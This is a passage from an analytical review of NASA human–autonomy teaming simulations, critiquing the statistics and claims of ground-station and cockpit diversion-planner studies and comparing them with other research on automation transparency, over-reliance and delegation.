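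The shorter time on other displays is harder to interpret. Those displays included flight instruments, airport charts and a national weather map. Strybel and colleagues had suggested that operators who spent time on them might be verifying the planner's advice. Like the pilots who opened fewer menus in the earlier experiments, operators in the teaming condition may have already had what they needed or may have become less careful.

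Part of the baseline's speed may also have come from participants skipping steps. One participant said in the debriefing that they sometimes forgot the paper checklist when very busy, which didn't happen with the electronic one. The three looking times in the table add up exactly to the total in each condition, so the total includes no separate time for reading paper. If the cameras didn't record that time, the baseline was slower than it appears.

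A 37.5-second delay matters more in some emergencies than in others. An airliner at cruising speed covers about five nautical miles in that time. The delay is trivial when a weather radar has failed, and over six diversions it adds up to less than four minutes of a 50-minute run. It matters more if there is a fire on board, or if a second aircraft needs help while the operator is still reading about the first.

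The delay would be worthwhile if it led operators to choose better airports, but nobody measured whether it did. Strybel and colleagues raise this question at the end of their results. They could have asked several experienced dispatchers to rank the airports for each event, with no time limit and no planner, and then compared the participants' choices with those rankings. Even recording how often the extra information changed an operator's mind would have helped, because spending 20 seconds reading a table doesn't benefit passengers if the operator then accepts the first airport anyway.

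### When people moved the sliders

Slider use gives a rare glimpse of what operators did with one particular feature.

| Event | Participants who changed a weight | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in the lavatory | 5 of 6 | Distance |
| Bad weather at the destination | 2 of 6 | Distance, arrival time |
| Fire in the wheel well | 1 of 6 | Arrival time |
| Medical emergency | 1 of 6 | Distance, arrival time |

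That makes nine recorded cases in roughly 36 diversions, and five of them involved the same event and the same slider. Five out of six people made the same correction, most likely because the preset weight was wrong, or at least looked wrong to them. The sliders let operators correct the weight, but a better preset would have saved them from having to do so during an aircraft fire.

The single adjustment during the wheel-well fire is harder to explain, since landing quickly matters there too. That fire broke out shortly after take-off, so a suitable airport may have been nearby and already at the top of the list. Each scenario also had only six events, so some participants may never have had a wheel-well fire with the sliders available.

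Nobody changed the weights for fuel, services or medical care. All the recorded changes concerned how soon the aircraft could land, which suggests that a single control for urgency might have served almost as well as the five sliders. Participants still rated the weights as very useful for diversion decisions (8.33). People can benefit from seeing the weights, or from knowing that they can change them, even if they rarely do so.

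### What six people can show

Researchers used paired tests for these comparisons, which set each participant's result in one condition against the same participant's result in the other. This removes much of the noise from differences between people, such as one dispatcher's habit of giving high ratings. The test statistic is

t = average change / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the individual changes, a measure of how much they varied from person to person, and n is the number of people. With six people, t must be above 2.57 (or below −2.57) to reach the 5% threshold. Dividing 2.57 by the square root of six gives 1.05, so the average change in the sample has to exceed 1.05 standard deviations to count as significant.

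The average change in a sample often falls below the true change by chance, so the true change has to be even larger for the test to detect it reliably. Researchers commonly aim for an 80% chance of a significant result, which with six people requires a true change of about 1.4 standard deviations. The test would miss a change of 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists often call a large effect, about two times in three.

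The non-significant results don't show that the features made no difference. On the questionnaire, participants' confidence in their own diversions rose by 1.5 points, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 0.84, which gives the reported t of 4.39. The acceptability of the recommendations rose by almost as much, 1.33 points, but the changes varied about twice as much between participants, so t was only about 1.9. If the true improvement in acceptability was as large as the one in the sample, a study of this size had only about a one-in-three chance of finding it significant.

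The significant results aren't wrong just because the sample was small, either. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, simulated groups of two to five and found that the false-positive rate was usually close to the intended 5%, but the test reached 80% power only for very large effects. These calculations also assume that the data follow a bell curve, according to UCLA's *power analysis for paired sample t test*, and ratings bunched near the top of a nine-point scale don't fit one well.

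Small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because only a large difference in a small sample can reach statistical significance. The 37.5-second delay is a good example, since its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 68 seconds. The features probably slowed people down, but the size of the delay is very uncertain.

Running many tests also raises the risk of a false positive. If the features had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive among the five questions in the first questionnaire would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. For the about 15 tests across the papers and talks, it would be 54%. The true risk is somewhat lower because the tests overlap (for instance, time spent on the planner is part of the total time).

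The Bonferroni correction, which is simple and rather strict, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The confidence result, with a p-value of about .007, passes if five tests are counted, but no result passes if all 15 are. That seems too strict for the timing data. Three of the 15 results were below .05, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average, and people with more to read would be expected to take longer. The rise in confidence is also plausible, but a replication would be useful.

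### Which feature made the difference?

If the lower workload is real, it might have come from the factor table, which saved operators from looking things up, or from the sliders, the electronic checklist or the explanations (if only one condition had them). The researchers switched all of these on and off together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

Participants may have liked the checklist for reasons unrelated to teaming. It was one of the teaming features because it showed which tasks belonged to the operator and which to the automation, but it also put the steps on the screen. One participant found it easier because "it eliminated a couple of the steps". Airliners such as the Boeing 777 have had electronic checklists since the 1990s, and their convenience can be explained without a theory of teamwork. Participants liked the checklist slightly more than the table or the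 weights (8.67 against 8.33 for each), though with six people that is a difference of only two points in total.

Testing features as a package can also hide effects that work in opposite directions. If the table saved an operator 10 seconds per diversion while the sliders and the checklist together added 48 seconds, the comparison would show a 38-second delay. A designer who wanted to speed things up might then remove the table, the only feature that saved time.

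The group could have separated the effects of the features by testing every combination of table, sliders and checklist. That would require eight versions, which at 50 minutes each would take a participant more than six and a half hours, not counting training. Adding the features one at a time would need only four versions, but it would show each feature's effect only when combined with those already added. Shorter scenarios would make either design more practical.

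Testing all the features together was still a sensible first step, because an airline deciding whether to replace a workstation mainly needs to know whether the new one is better, whatever the reason. But the group wanted general principles that designers could apply to other automation, so it was important to know whether people were responding to transparency, negotiation or a good checklist.

### What went wrong

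A small study is much better at finding faults than at measuring benefits. If a fault troubles one user in three, there is a 91% chance that at least one of six participants will run into it. Brandt and colleagues say their main purpose was to demonstrate the features and gather feedback, and six people were a reasonable number for that.

Voice control was the least successful feature. Operators could select aircraft and start the planner by speaking, but the system recognized some operators' speech well and others' badly. On average, they did not prefer voice to the mouse (4.17), though their answers varied widely. They agreed only slightly that voice control would be more useful if it worked better (6.33), so better speech recognition might not be enough to change their preference.

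The spoken announcements were more popular. Participants found them useful for alerts (7.17) and somewhat useful for arrivals (5.50), but thought there were too many. One said the announcements of new routes during a diversion became "somewhat mundane." As in the previous experiment, the synthetic voice talked over both the operator and the pilot. Announcements that are helpful for one flight can easily become a nuisance with 30, and an operator who learns to ignore routine messages may miss an important one.

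Participants were unsure about the goals of some plays. This is a problem for the checklists too, because someone who doesn't know what a list of steps is for can't tell when to abandon it. One participant didn't want to depend on the electronic checklist alone and also kept the paper one at hand.

Brandt and colleagues add in their slides that "airlines hate diverts" and that the ground station needs tools to help avoid them. This is a fair criticism of the whole simulation, because the planner helped operators choose a new airport, but a good dispatcher first asks whether the flight needs one. A storm at the destination, for example, might pass before the aircraft arrives.

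### How later summaries described the results

The group's accounts of this simulation became more favourable as they became shorter. In April 2017, Lachter and colleagues said in a talk that the teaming features "reduced the workload relative to no HAT (rated 8.33 out of 9)", and Shively (2017) used the same words two weeks later in *Tech Activity Update*. But 8.33 is the preference rating, which doesn't measure how much the workload fell. Later in both talks, the speakers gave the ratings made during the runs and called the reduction only "marginally significant".

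Later abstracts omitted that qualification. In the abstract of a July talk, Brandt, Russell and colleagues (2017) said that participants reported reduced workload, which is accurate but incomplete. Strybel and colleagues wrote in their published abstract that workload was lower, without mentioning that the difference missed the usual significance threshold, though they did mention that operators took longer.

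The July slides also list increased situation awareness as a result, but the evidence is again a preference rating. The researchers could have measured situation awareness by pausing the simulation and asking operators which aircraft had a problem or where a particular flight was heading. The same slides give the planner a usefulness rating of 5.83, while the paper gives 7.33. The slide is probably wrong, because no six whole-number ratings could produce both that average and the standard deviation listed with it, and the paper reports 5.83 for a different question.

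In October 2017, Shively wrote for a NATO working group, in *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, that the data suggested "potential advantages and disadvantages" of teaming, which is a fair description. The following year, Battiste and colleagues wrote that workload was lower "as measured by both subjective rating and eye-gaze duration data". The eye-gaze data do not show lower workload. Strybel and colleagues recorded where people looked to find out whether they used the new tools, and found that they looked at the planner for almost twice as long. Battiste and colleagues also name the planner and the alerting system as the features participants preferred, although both were part of the baseline, and they do not mention the slower decisions.

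## The cockpit simulation with airline pilots

A dispatcher can't divert a flight without the captain's agreement, so the group next moved its planner, plays and checklists into the cockpit. Twelve airline pilots flew a Boeing 737 simulator with and without the teaming features. The pilots preferred to have the features, although the features made no measurable difference to how long the pilots took, how hard they felt they were working, how well they thought they understood the situation or how much they trusted the automation.

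### From thirty aircraft to one

The simulator was at the University of Iowa and had a moving base that imitated the motion of flight. Researchers at California State University, Long Beach, about 1,500 miles away, played the dispatchers and air traffic controllers and talked to the pilot over a voice link. A network connected the two laboratories during six weeks of testing. NASA Ames and the avionics company Rockwell Collins supported the work.

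All twelve pilots flew for a major US airline, and ten were first officers. According to *Analysis of Airline Pilots Subjective Feedback to Human Autonomy Teaming* (Cover, Reichlen and colleagues, 2018), only one pilot flew the 737 at the time, while the others flew different Boeing types, most often the 777. The tablet with NASA's software was on the wall to the left of the captain's seat, so the first officers were probably also sitting on the opposite side from usual. An unfamiliar aircraft and seat would make the job harder with both versions of the software. This wouldn't favour either version, but it could make a small benefit harder to detect.

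Each pilot flew six scenarios in a day, three with the teaming condition and three with the baseline, and half the pilots started with each condition. The scenarios were meant to last 12 to 15 minutes, though Cover and colleagues report that they typically lasted 15 to 20 and that a few ran past 30. A problem arose about four minutes into each scenario. There were two problems at each of three levels of severity, and no pilot faced the same one twice. The most severe included a fire in the wheel well and a medical emergency, in which researchers also played a flight attendant and a medical adviser on the ground.

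In both conditions, an alert appeared on the tablet, the pilot acknowledged it and called the matching play by touch or voice, and the planner then recommended four airports. In the baseline condition, the pilot saw no reasons for the recommendations and had to find the right checklist in the quick reference handbook, the paper manual of emergency procedures in the centre console. A pilot who disliked all four airports had to plan a diversion without the planner's help.

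In the teaming condition, the tablet also had the table of factors, the sliders and the electronic checklist from the ground station, with the checklist adapted for the cockpit.

In both conditions, the pilot could ask the dispatcher about the weather and other airports, and needed clearance from air traffic control to change the route. The baseline pilot therefore had more access to explanations than the bare list suggests, because he or she could ask a person why the planner had passed over a nearby airport.

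### Time, attention and workload

Pilots took almost exactly the same time to deal with an event in both conditions. This is better than the earlier result at the ground station, where operators took about 60% longer with the features, and paper may explain the difference.

Cameras in the cockpit recorded where the pilots were looking. Pilots looked at the tablet about 47% of the time with the features and 34% without them. They looked at documents 10% of the time with the features and 18% without them. Both differences were significant. The electronic checklist seems to have made up for some of the extra time pilots spent looking at the fuller display. The researchers couldn't confirm this because, as at the ground station, they switched all the features on and off together.

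The shift towards the tablet is also weak evidence that pilots were using the planner. Moving the checklist from the handbook to the tablet would make pilots look at the tablet more, even if they never looked at the table of factors. The "documents" category was also imprecise, because it included time spent questioning the flight attendant.

By subtraction, pilots spent about 43% of the time looking at the flight instruments with the features and 48% without. The Long Beach researchers write that pilots looked at the instruments less in the teaming condition, but the difference was not significant in their own analysis. It deserves a larger test, because five percentage points of a ten-minute event would be half a minute less spent watching the instruments of a malfunctioning aircraft.

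After each flight, pilots rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). This questionnaire asks about demands such as mental effort, time pressure and frustration, and combines the answers into a score from 0 to 100. Scores averaged about 46 for the most severe events and about 32 for the others, a significant difference (p < .0001). The teaming features had no significant effect on workload at any level of severity.

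Pilots also rated their situation awareness using the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) questionnaire. Neither the features nor the severity of the event significantly changed those scores. Battiste and colleagues also report that trust didn't differ between the conditions.

With only twelve pilots, the simulation could have missed a real benefit, but the workload ratings help limit how large it could have been. Cover and colleagues analysed these ratings separately and also found no significant effect of the features (F(1,54) = 2.19, p = .145). But they describe workload scores as generally higher with the features, among both more and less experienced pilots.

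Cover and colleagues' statistics can be used to estimate the size of the difference. The square root of 2.19 is 1.48, so the two conditions differed by 1.48 standard errors. Their test statistics for the differences between scenarios, compared with the average scores for each level of severity, imply that one standard error was about 2.3 points. Scores were therefore about 3.4 points higher with the features, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 point lower to 8 points higher.

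This reconstruction draws on two published analyses and takes the direction of the difference from Cover and colleagues' description of their graphs. If that description is right, the ratings nearly rule out a useful reduction in workload. The average score across all flights was about 37, so a one-point fall would be about 3%.

Cover and colleagues also compared the seven pilots who had more than 10,000 flying hours with the five who had fewer. The more experienced group reported significantly lower workload (p = .026). However, the analysis treated all 72 flights as independent when they came from only 12 pilots, so a pilot who tended to report low workload would be counted six times. This makes the evidence weaker than the p-value implies.

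### What pilots did with the recommendations

The Long Beach researchers reported that five of the twelve pilots never moved a slider, two did so in only one scenario, and three used the sliders at every level of severity.

The totals by severity suggest that use was lower still. Three pilots moved a slider in the low-severity event, six in the moderate one and four in the severe one, which makes 13 occasions. The three regular users account for nine of those, leaving four for the four other pilots who moved a slider, so each of them must have done it once. By that count, nine of the twelve pilots used the sliders once or not at all.

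Low use isn't necessarily a failure, because a pilot who is happy with the recommendation has no reason to adjust anything. The choices in the most severe events are harder to excuse. Most pilots took the planner's first choice when the event was mild, but far fewer did when it was severe. The middle row of this table is the total of twelve pilots minus those in the other two rows.

| Pilot's choice in the severe event | Teaming | Baseline |
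|---|---|---|
| The planner's top recommendation | 4 | 6 |
| One of its other recommendations | 4 | 3 |
| None of its recommendations | 4 | 3 |

With the features, eight pilots turned down the planner's top recommendation, but only four moved a slider in that event. So at least four rejected the recommendation without using the only control that could have conveyed their disagreement to the planner. They picked another airport from the list or went elsewhere.

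Choosing the second airport on the list was probably quicker than changing the weights, which meant deciding which factor was wrong, guessing how far to move its slider, and requesting recommendations again. A pilot with a fire on board already knows that the aircraft should land soon and gains little from entering that into a tablet. The sliders were the main feature for two-way communication, but most pilots did not use them in the events where pilots disagreed most with the planner.

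Some pilots may not have been sure how the sliders worked. Battiste and colleagues report that pilots asked for better labels on the ends of the scale. Pilots also wanted a voice interface that understood ordinary speech instead of set phrases.

A more serious complaint was that the map didn't show storms. According to Cover and colleagues, pilots sometimes questioned why a proposed route avoided airspace that looked clear. The planner had a good reason for the detour, but pilots couldn't see it on the display. Users of the earlier ground station had the same problem, and the new rows and weights didn't solve it. Drawing the storms on the map would have helped more than adding another number to the table.

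Acceptances fell from six to four, but these numbers are much too small to show that reasons made pilots more critical. If the features had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about two times in three. As at the ground station, there are also no scores for the airports that people chose.

### Did using the tablet reduce workload?

One result favoured the new tools. In the teaming condition, pilots tended to report lower workload and better situation awareness when they spent a larger share of an event looking at the tablet. In the baseline condition, tablet time was unrelated to either rating. The Long Beach researchers suggested that the features might help people who used them, but that this benefit didn't show in the average because many pilots hardly used them.

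The two ratings were also closely related, since pilots who reported low workload usually reported good situation awareness. To separate them, the researchers calculated semi-partial correlations, which measure how tablet time relates to one rating after removing its overlap with the other. The correlation with workload shrank to −.28, which was only marginally significant and accounts for about 8% of the variation in workload. The correlation with situation awareness fell to .21 and was no longer significant.

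Part of the overlap comes from the way SART works. A guide to the scale, *Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART)*, gives this formula:

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation requires, and supply is how much attention the person has available. A lighter workload can raise the score even if the pilot understands the situation no better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot rates understanding at 15, demand at 12 and supply at 16, for a score of 19. If a handier checklist lowers demand to 9, the score rises to 22.

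This makes the adjusted figures hard to interpret. Removing the overlap with SART also removes some of the workload that the researchers wanted to study, so the drop to −.28 doesn't prove that the original relationship was spurious. Some of the overlap may also be real. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that when people operated unmanned vehicles, their situation awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose, though individuals differed considerably.

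Even the unadjusted correlation can't show that looking at the tablet made the job easier. Low workload could instead have led to more tablet time, because a pilot who has the aircraft under control has time to read a table of airports, while one who is struggling looks at the instruments. Skill might also explain the correlation, if skilled pilots both find the job easier and learn new software faster.

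The type of event could also have contributed. Pilots looked at the tablet most during moderately severe events, which they rated as no harder than the mild ones. Combining those flights with the severe ones would link more tablet time to lower workload even if the tablet had no effect on workload. But this can't be the whole explanation, because pilots' attention followed the same pattern in the baseline condition, where tablet time and workload were unrelated.

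The comparison between conditions is better evidence about cause because the researchers decided when each pilot had the features. Adding them raised tablet time from 34% to 47%, but workload did not fall, which suggests that more time with the tablet does not reliably reduce workload.

The features could still have helped some pilots and burdened others by a similar amount. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much pilots use the tools, for example by training half of them thoroughly, rather than just observe who uses them.

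### Explaining the missing benefit

One explanation the Long Beach researchers offered was that the pilots had received very little training. This is plausible, because the tablet had separate pages for the route, the approach, the runway, plays and alerts, and pilots needed a laminated card to remember the voice commands. Ground-station operators in the earlier simulation had trained for three and a half hours. In their talk on that simulation, Strybel and colleagues had said that evaluations of teaming must cover long-term use and have enough statistical power. The airline pilots flew only three short flights with the features, far too few to evaluate long-term use.

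Pilots would probably use the tablet faster with more practice, but they will rarely face a wheel-well fire, so they won't get that practice in ordinary flying. An airline would have to pay for simulator training, and would reasonably want to know first that trained pilots do better with the tool.

The researchers also wondered whether their questionnaires were too insensitive, and independent research supports this concern. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) tested the NASA-TLX workload scale on a representative task in human–computer interaction. They found little evidence that it was sensitive to the differences that researchers in that field care about. These are often differences between two versions of an interface, which the cockpit simulation also compared.

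Still, the scale clearly distinguished severe events from mild ones in this simulator. It might have missed a small reduction in workload, but it should have detected one close to the difference between a serious emergency and a minor fault.

The case against SART is stronger, because its scores did not differ even with the severity of the event. A severe event demands more attention, which lowers the score, but pilots may also concentrate harder, which raises it. Pilots also can't report what they have failed to notice. The similar SART scores are therefore weak evidence about whether the table of factors improved the pilots' grasp of the situation.

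Differences between pilots are a third possibility. The Long Beach researchers cite work on people who supervise robots, in which attention control, spatial ability and video game experience affected how people used automation. They don't report measuring any of these in the twelve pilots. Such differences could explain why slider use varied widely, but an airline has to equip all its pilots and would still see no improvement on average.

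The researchers also suggested that explanations matter less when a decision is urgent. That fits the pilots' choices in severe events, and pilots in the earlier experiments had also kept looking for alternatives to high-risk recommendations even when they could see the reasons. But if urgency cancelled out the benefit, the features should have helped in the milder events, where pilots had time to read. They didn't reduce workload there either, and the difference between conditions did not change significantly with severity on any measure.

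A simpler explanation is that the baseline left little for the features to improve. It already detected the problem, offered plays and listed four airports, and the pilot had a dispatcher to consult and only one aircraft to think about. A table that gathers the facts may be more useful to an operator who follows 30 flights and knows little about the recent state of each one than to a pilot who has been flying the aircraft and often already has a destination in mind.

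The pilots' comments support this. Many told Cover and colleagues that the tool was useful for confirming what they already planned to do. Confirmation has some value, especially for a pilot flying without a copilot, but it wouldn't make the decision faster. It matters more whether the tool would catch an occasional bad decision, and testing that would require many more simulated flights or deliberately misleading situations.

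### What pilots preferred

At the end of the day's simulations, pilots compared the two versions on a scale where 5, the midpoint, meant no preference. They significantly preferred the teaming version on four of the five questions: workload, efficiency, integrating information and keeping up with important tasks. They also agreed they would like such a tool for real flights. One pilot credited it with "a 75% reduction in workload".

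Nothing like that appears in the ratings pilots made after each flight. Honest answers to a direct comparison can differ from honest ratings of separate flights. A direct comparison is a good way to detect a small but consistent benefit, such as not having to search a handbook, that variation between flights can hide. But it also depends more on memory and, as at the ground station, on what people think of a version they know is new.

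The pilots had no significant preference on the remaining question, about situation awareness, although the ground station operators had strongly favoured the features on that point. This result is disappointing for transparency, but it makes the pilots' other answers more credible, because pilots who were only being polite would probably have favoured the features on every question.

The ratings after each flight are a better guide to workload than the preferences, which better indicate whether pilots would be willing to use the tablet. Pilots rated each flight while it was fresh in their minds, on a scale that was clearly sensitive to harder events. The group had seen preferences differ from measured results before, when pilots preferred the original emergency planner even in mild weather, where it had not measurably helped them.

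The summaries of the cockpit simulation blur this distinction. In their abstract, Battiste and colleagues write that pilots reported easier diversion decisions and lower workload with the features. They later report no difference in workload between the conditions. The abstract is defensible if "reported" refers to the final questionnaire and the pilots' comments, but few readers would guess that the same pilots' ratings of each flight showed no reduction in workload.

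The simulation found no difference in trust, and none of the accounts describes a test with deliberately bad recommendations. The abstract nevertheless ends with the claim that the features increase trust in the automation when trust is appropriate and reduce it when it isn't.

Matessa, Vu and colleagues (2018) write in the abstract of *Using Distributed Simulation to Investigate Human-Autonomy Teaming* that both subjective and objective measures of workload were lower with the features. Their paper covers both the ground station and the cockpit, and workload ratings at the ground station did tend to be lower. For the cockpit, the claim is wrong about both kinds of measure, unless a stated preference counts as a measure of workload.

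Cover and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the features did not significantly worsen workload or situation awareness, and that pilots would welcome the software on a tablet. Those findings would support offering it to today's two-pilot crews as an extra source of advice. Flying with one pilot would require much stronger evidence, because the software would have to take over a substantial part of the second pilot's work, and these twelve pilots did not find their workload any lower when they used it.

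## Results from other research groups on the same principles

NASA switched the teaming features on and off together in its simulations, so the results don't show which principle helped. Other research groups have varied explanation and delegation separately, mostly with different software and rarely with airline crews. Their results favour letting people decide when automation takes over a task, and are mixed on whether explanations help. Surprisingly few of their results address whether people decide better when they can argue with the software.

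*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest review of the early work. It covers 76 papers, all of which used simulations. Of these, 57 concerned military or emergency tasks, and 33 used one of just two simulators, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers implies. O'Neill and colleagues counted software as a team member only if it could at least propose an action and carry it out once a person agreed. NASA's planner, which ranks airports and leaves the operator to send the route, would barely qualify. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and still found the evidence scattered across fields and concepts.

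### Transparency

O'Neill and colleagues call the findings on transparency mixed. In some experiments, people who saw more of the software's reasoning performed better, trusted it more and felt less frustrated. One of these experiments also found a trend towards higher workload, possibly because people had more information to process. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's 2024 review of 17 experiments was more favourable. It found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without extra workload, when people responded to the software's proposals or supervised it, both of which a dispatcher does when using NASA's planner.

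A recent experiment with military pilots seems to contradict this. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) advise the US Army to hide the automation's reasoning during operations unless it is needed.

The 24 Army aviators averaged about 2,600 flying hours. Each did four ten-minute runs on a desktop program that involved four jobs at once: responding to warning lights, retuning radios on spoken instructions, holding a drifting circle on a target, and balancing fuel between tanks. The software estimated how busy the aviator was. When the estimate crossed a limit, the software either suggested taking over a job or took it over without asking. In the transparent condition, an extra panel showed the estimate and the limits, and let the aviator partly adjust how the software made its decisions. In the opaque condition, the aviator saw only a switch for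 each job. Each aviator's four runs covered every combination of display (transparent or opaque) and handoff (suggested or automatic).

The researchers measured workload with questionnaires, task scores, heart activity and pupil size. To measure situation awareness, they paused the program at intervals and asked the pilots what was happening. They could check these answers, unlike the self-ratings in NASA's cockpit simulation.

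They concluded that the transparent display raised workload (p = .002), lowered situation awareness (p = .005) and had no reliable effect on trust (p = .098). Several of their averages differ in the opposite direction. The table combines their figures for both kinds of handoff, with p-values they corrected for the number of tests.

| Measure | Opaque | Transparent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 | < .001 |
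| Score for monitoring the warning lights (0–100) | 65.2 | 67.5 | .001 |
| Comprehension of the current situation (0–1) | 0.78 | 0.70 | .006 |
| Projection of what would happen next (0–1) | 0.29 | 0.63 | < .001 |
| Workload rating after each run (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 | .77 |
| Workload rating during each run (1–10) | 5.2 | 5.3 | .56 |

These averages show that the aviators were better at multitasking and monitoring with transparency, although Vogl and colleagues write that it made them worse at both. The researchers multiplied the performance scores by −1 so that a higher number would always mean more workload, then probably misread the higher numbers as better performance. Before the reversal, a higher monitoring score did mean better performance, because Vogl, McCurry and colleagues (2024), in *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery*, define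 the score so that faster responses earn more points.

The overall workload test can show that the two displays differed but not which one was harder to use, because it combined statistical components that have no natural direction. The aviators' own workload ratings hardly differed between the displays.

For situation awareness, the transparent display lowered comprehension a little and raised projection a lot, although the report says both were better with the opaque display. One comprehension question asked which jobs the software had recently been doing, and one projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt. The first kind of knowledge is more useful to a pilot, so the large gain in projection may matter less than its size suggests.

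If the table is right, the experiment gives little reason to hide the automation's reasoning. It agrees with NASA's cockpit simulation, where workload ratings didn't fall when pilots had more information. It conflicts with NASA's experiments on explanation, in which giving reasons raised trust, but the explanations were very different. NASA's planner gave reasons for its runway recommendations, which helped pilots with a decision they had to make, while the Army's panel mostly showed aviators the software's estimate of how busy they were.

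### When the advice is wrong

NASA's main experiment on explanation included no deliberately bad advice, so it couldn't show whether pilots who trusted the planner more would still catch its mistakes. Researchers elsewhere have tested this many times, though seldom with pilots.

*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports from earlier research that explanations often lead people to trust an AI system blindly and follow it when it is wrong, and that this can happen to experts too. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), also summarizing related research, reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the software's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone.

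That condition gives designers a fairly practical test for each line of an explanation. A dispatcher can compare a stated cloud ceiling with the weather broadcast in a few seconds, and will probably notice a wrong figure. To check a route's "moderate" risk rating, the dispatcher would have to repeat much of the planner's calculation. A hurried dispatcher will probably accept or ignore the rating, and a more detailed explanation may make it more persuasive without making it easier to check.

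A 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which O'Neill and colleagues include, used a task closer to NASA's. People chose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles, and software recommended one of the plans, sometimes wrongly. When the software explained more of its reasoning, people became better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones, and their workload did not rise. The explanations followed the same three-level model that Sadler and colleagues used for NASA's planner. So explanations of this kind can improve judgement as well as trust, at least when people have two plans to compare.

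O'Neill and colleagues cite NASA's own experiment, by Sadler and colleagues, as a sign that transparency may create complacency. The wider research on over-reliance makes this a serious concern.

Telling people how reliable the software is has helped more consistently than giving them reasons. Zhang and colleagues report that showing a model's confidence has repeatedly helped people judge when to rely on it, if the confidence matches how often the model is right. O'Neill and colleagues found that people coped better with unreliable software when they knew its limits. The designers of NASA's ground station did not show how sure the planner was of its ranking, so they left out one of the better-supported parts of their own principle.

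Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. This reduces over-reliance, according to both *Trusting the Tool* and Zhang and colleagues. However, users dislike it, and they get no help while they are deciding, which would be a serious drawback for a pilot dealing with a fire on board.

### Helping pilots before an emergency

Zhang and colleagues tested a way to support pilots while still helping them think for themselves. Of the studies outside NASA, theirs is the closest to NASA's work because it tested 32 professional pilots on diversions. The researchers came from German universities, the research institute fortiss and Airbus Defence and Space.

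The researchers built four versions of a diversion aid. All four had a map and a table of nearby airports. The table gave runway, weather and operational information, the time to each airport and the fuel that would remain on arrival.

| Version | What the aid added |
|---|---|
| Baseline | No AI support |
| Recommendations | Up to three recommended airports once the pilot selected the type of emergency |
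| Continuous support | Warnings about possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, but no recommendations |
| Combined | Continuous support, plus recommendations in an emergency |

The version with recommendations resembled NASA's ground station. Selecting an emergency loaded a suitable set of criteria, much as a play in that station set the planner's weights. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed, and pilots could edit the criteria if they disagreed with them.

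Continuous support, by contrast, began during normal flight. For example, the aid might mark a wet runway at one airport, so a pilot could rule that airport out before anything went wrong. This suits pilots, who already keep a backup plan in mind during the cruise. In an emergency, they would have their own assessment to compare with the software's.

Zhang and colleagues expected continuous support to reduce over-reliance but slow decisions, and expected combining it with recommendations to make decisions both safer and faster. They found that pilots accepted continuous support better than recommendations and thought more about factors the software had no information on. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of help. The findings Zhang and colleagues highlight do not include reduced over-reliance, which was the most important prediction for safety.

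The gain in speed is the opposite of what NASA found with its ground station, where operators had the extra information only after a problem arose, so reading it delayed their decisions. Pilots using the combined version could do some of that reading beforehand. The aids differed in too many other ways for a clean comparison, but the contrast suggests that the timing of explanations may matter as much as their amount. That idea also fits the comments of NASA's cockpit pilots, many of whom used the planner to confirm a destination they already had in mind.

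This would be harder for an operator following 30 flights. Warnings about every possible airport for every flight would be overwhelming, and NASA's participants already thought their ground station made too many announcements.

### Two-way communication

None of the four versions that Zhang and colleagues tested offered only recommendations, with criteria that pilots couldn't edit, so their experiment can't show whether editing the criteria improved pilots' choices. NASA's tests of its sliders have the same gap. A proper test would give two groups the same recommendations, some of them wrong, let only one group question or correct them, and score both groups' decisions against the best answer.

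In the experiment closest to such a test, cited by Zhang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues let people interact with a model's explanations instead of only reading them. They hoped that this would make people think harder about the advice, but it did not reduce over-reliance. Most studies of this kind use simple, artificial tasks and volunteers with no special expertise. Volunteers working on an unfamiliar problem often have nothing to contribute to the conversation, unlike a dispatcher who knows that a hospital has closed. The result is evidence that interaction is not enough by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about what an expert could do with it.

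Research on team communication supports a different part of the principle. O'Neill and colleagues found that all-human teams nearly always outperformed teams that included software. Human teammates were better at offering information before anyone asked for it, while teams with software had to repeat requests more often. In one experiment, teams that exchanged more messages performed worse. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* also reports that teams with software coordinate less well, especially when something unexpected happens, and attributes this to the software's failure to anticipate what its teammates need. The two reviews probably draw on some of the same drone simulations, so they shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

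This supports NASA's alerts, which appeared without the user asking, more than its sliders. The hard part is choosing what the software should report unprompted, because software that reports everything anticipates people's needs no better than software that reports nothing.

Current language models can let operators ask questions in ordinary speech, which NASA's cockpit pilots wanted. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a graphical dashboard for industrial decisions. An earlier exploratory study by the same researchers suggested that a chatbot takes less effort to use than a dashboard but can make the evidence behind its answers harder to inspect. A dashboard keeps the data visible. A dispatcher might therefore do best with both, asking aloud why the planner recommends Cheyenne and then checking the reply against the table of factors.

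### Delegation

The Army experiment provides better evidence on delegation than on transparency. When the aviators could accept or decline the software's suggestions, they scored 0.84 out of 1 on comprehension, compared with 0.64 when the software took over and returned jobs without asking (p < .001). They also scored much higher on the radio task, 69 compared with 44. Workload ratings were about the same, so making these decisions did not noticeably burden them.

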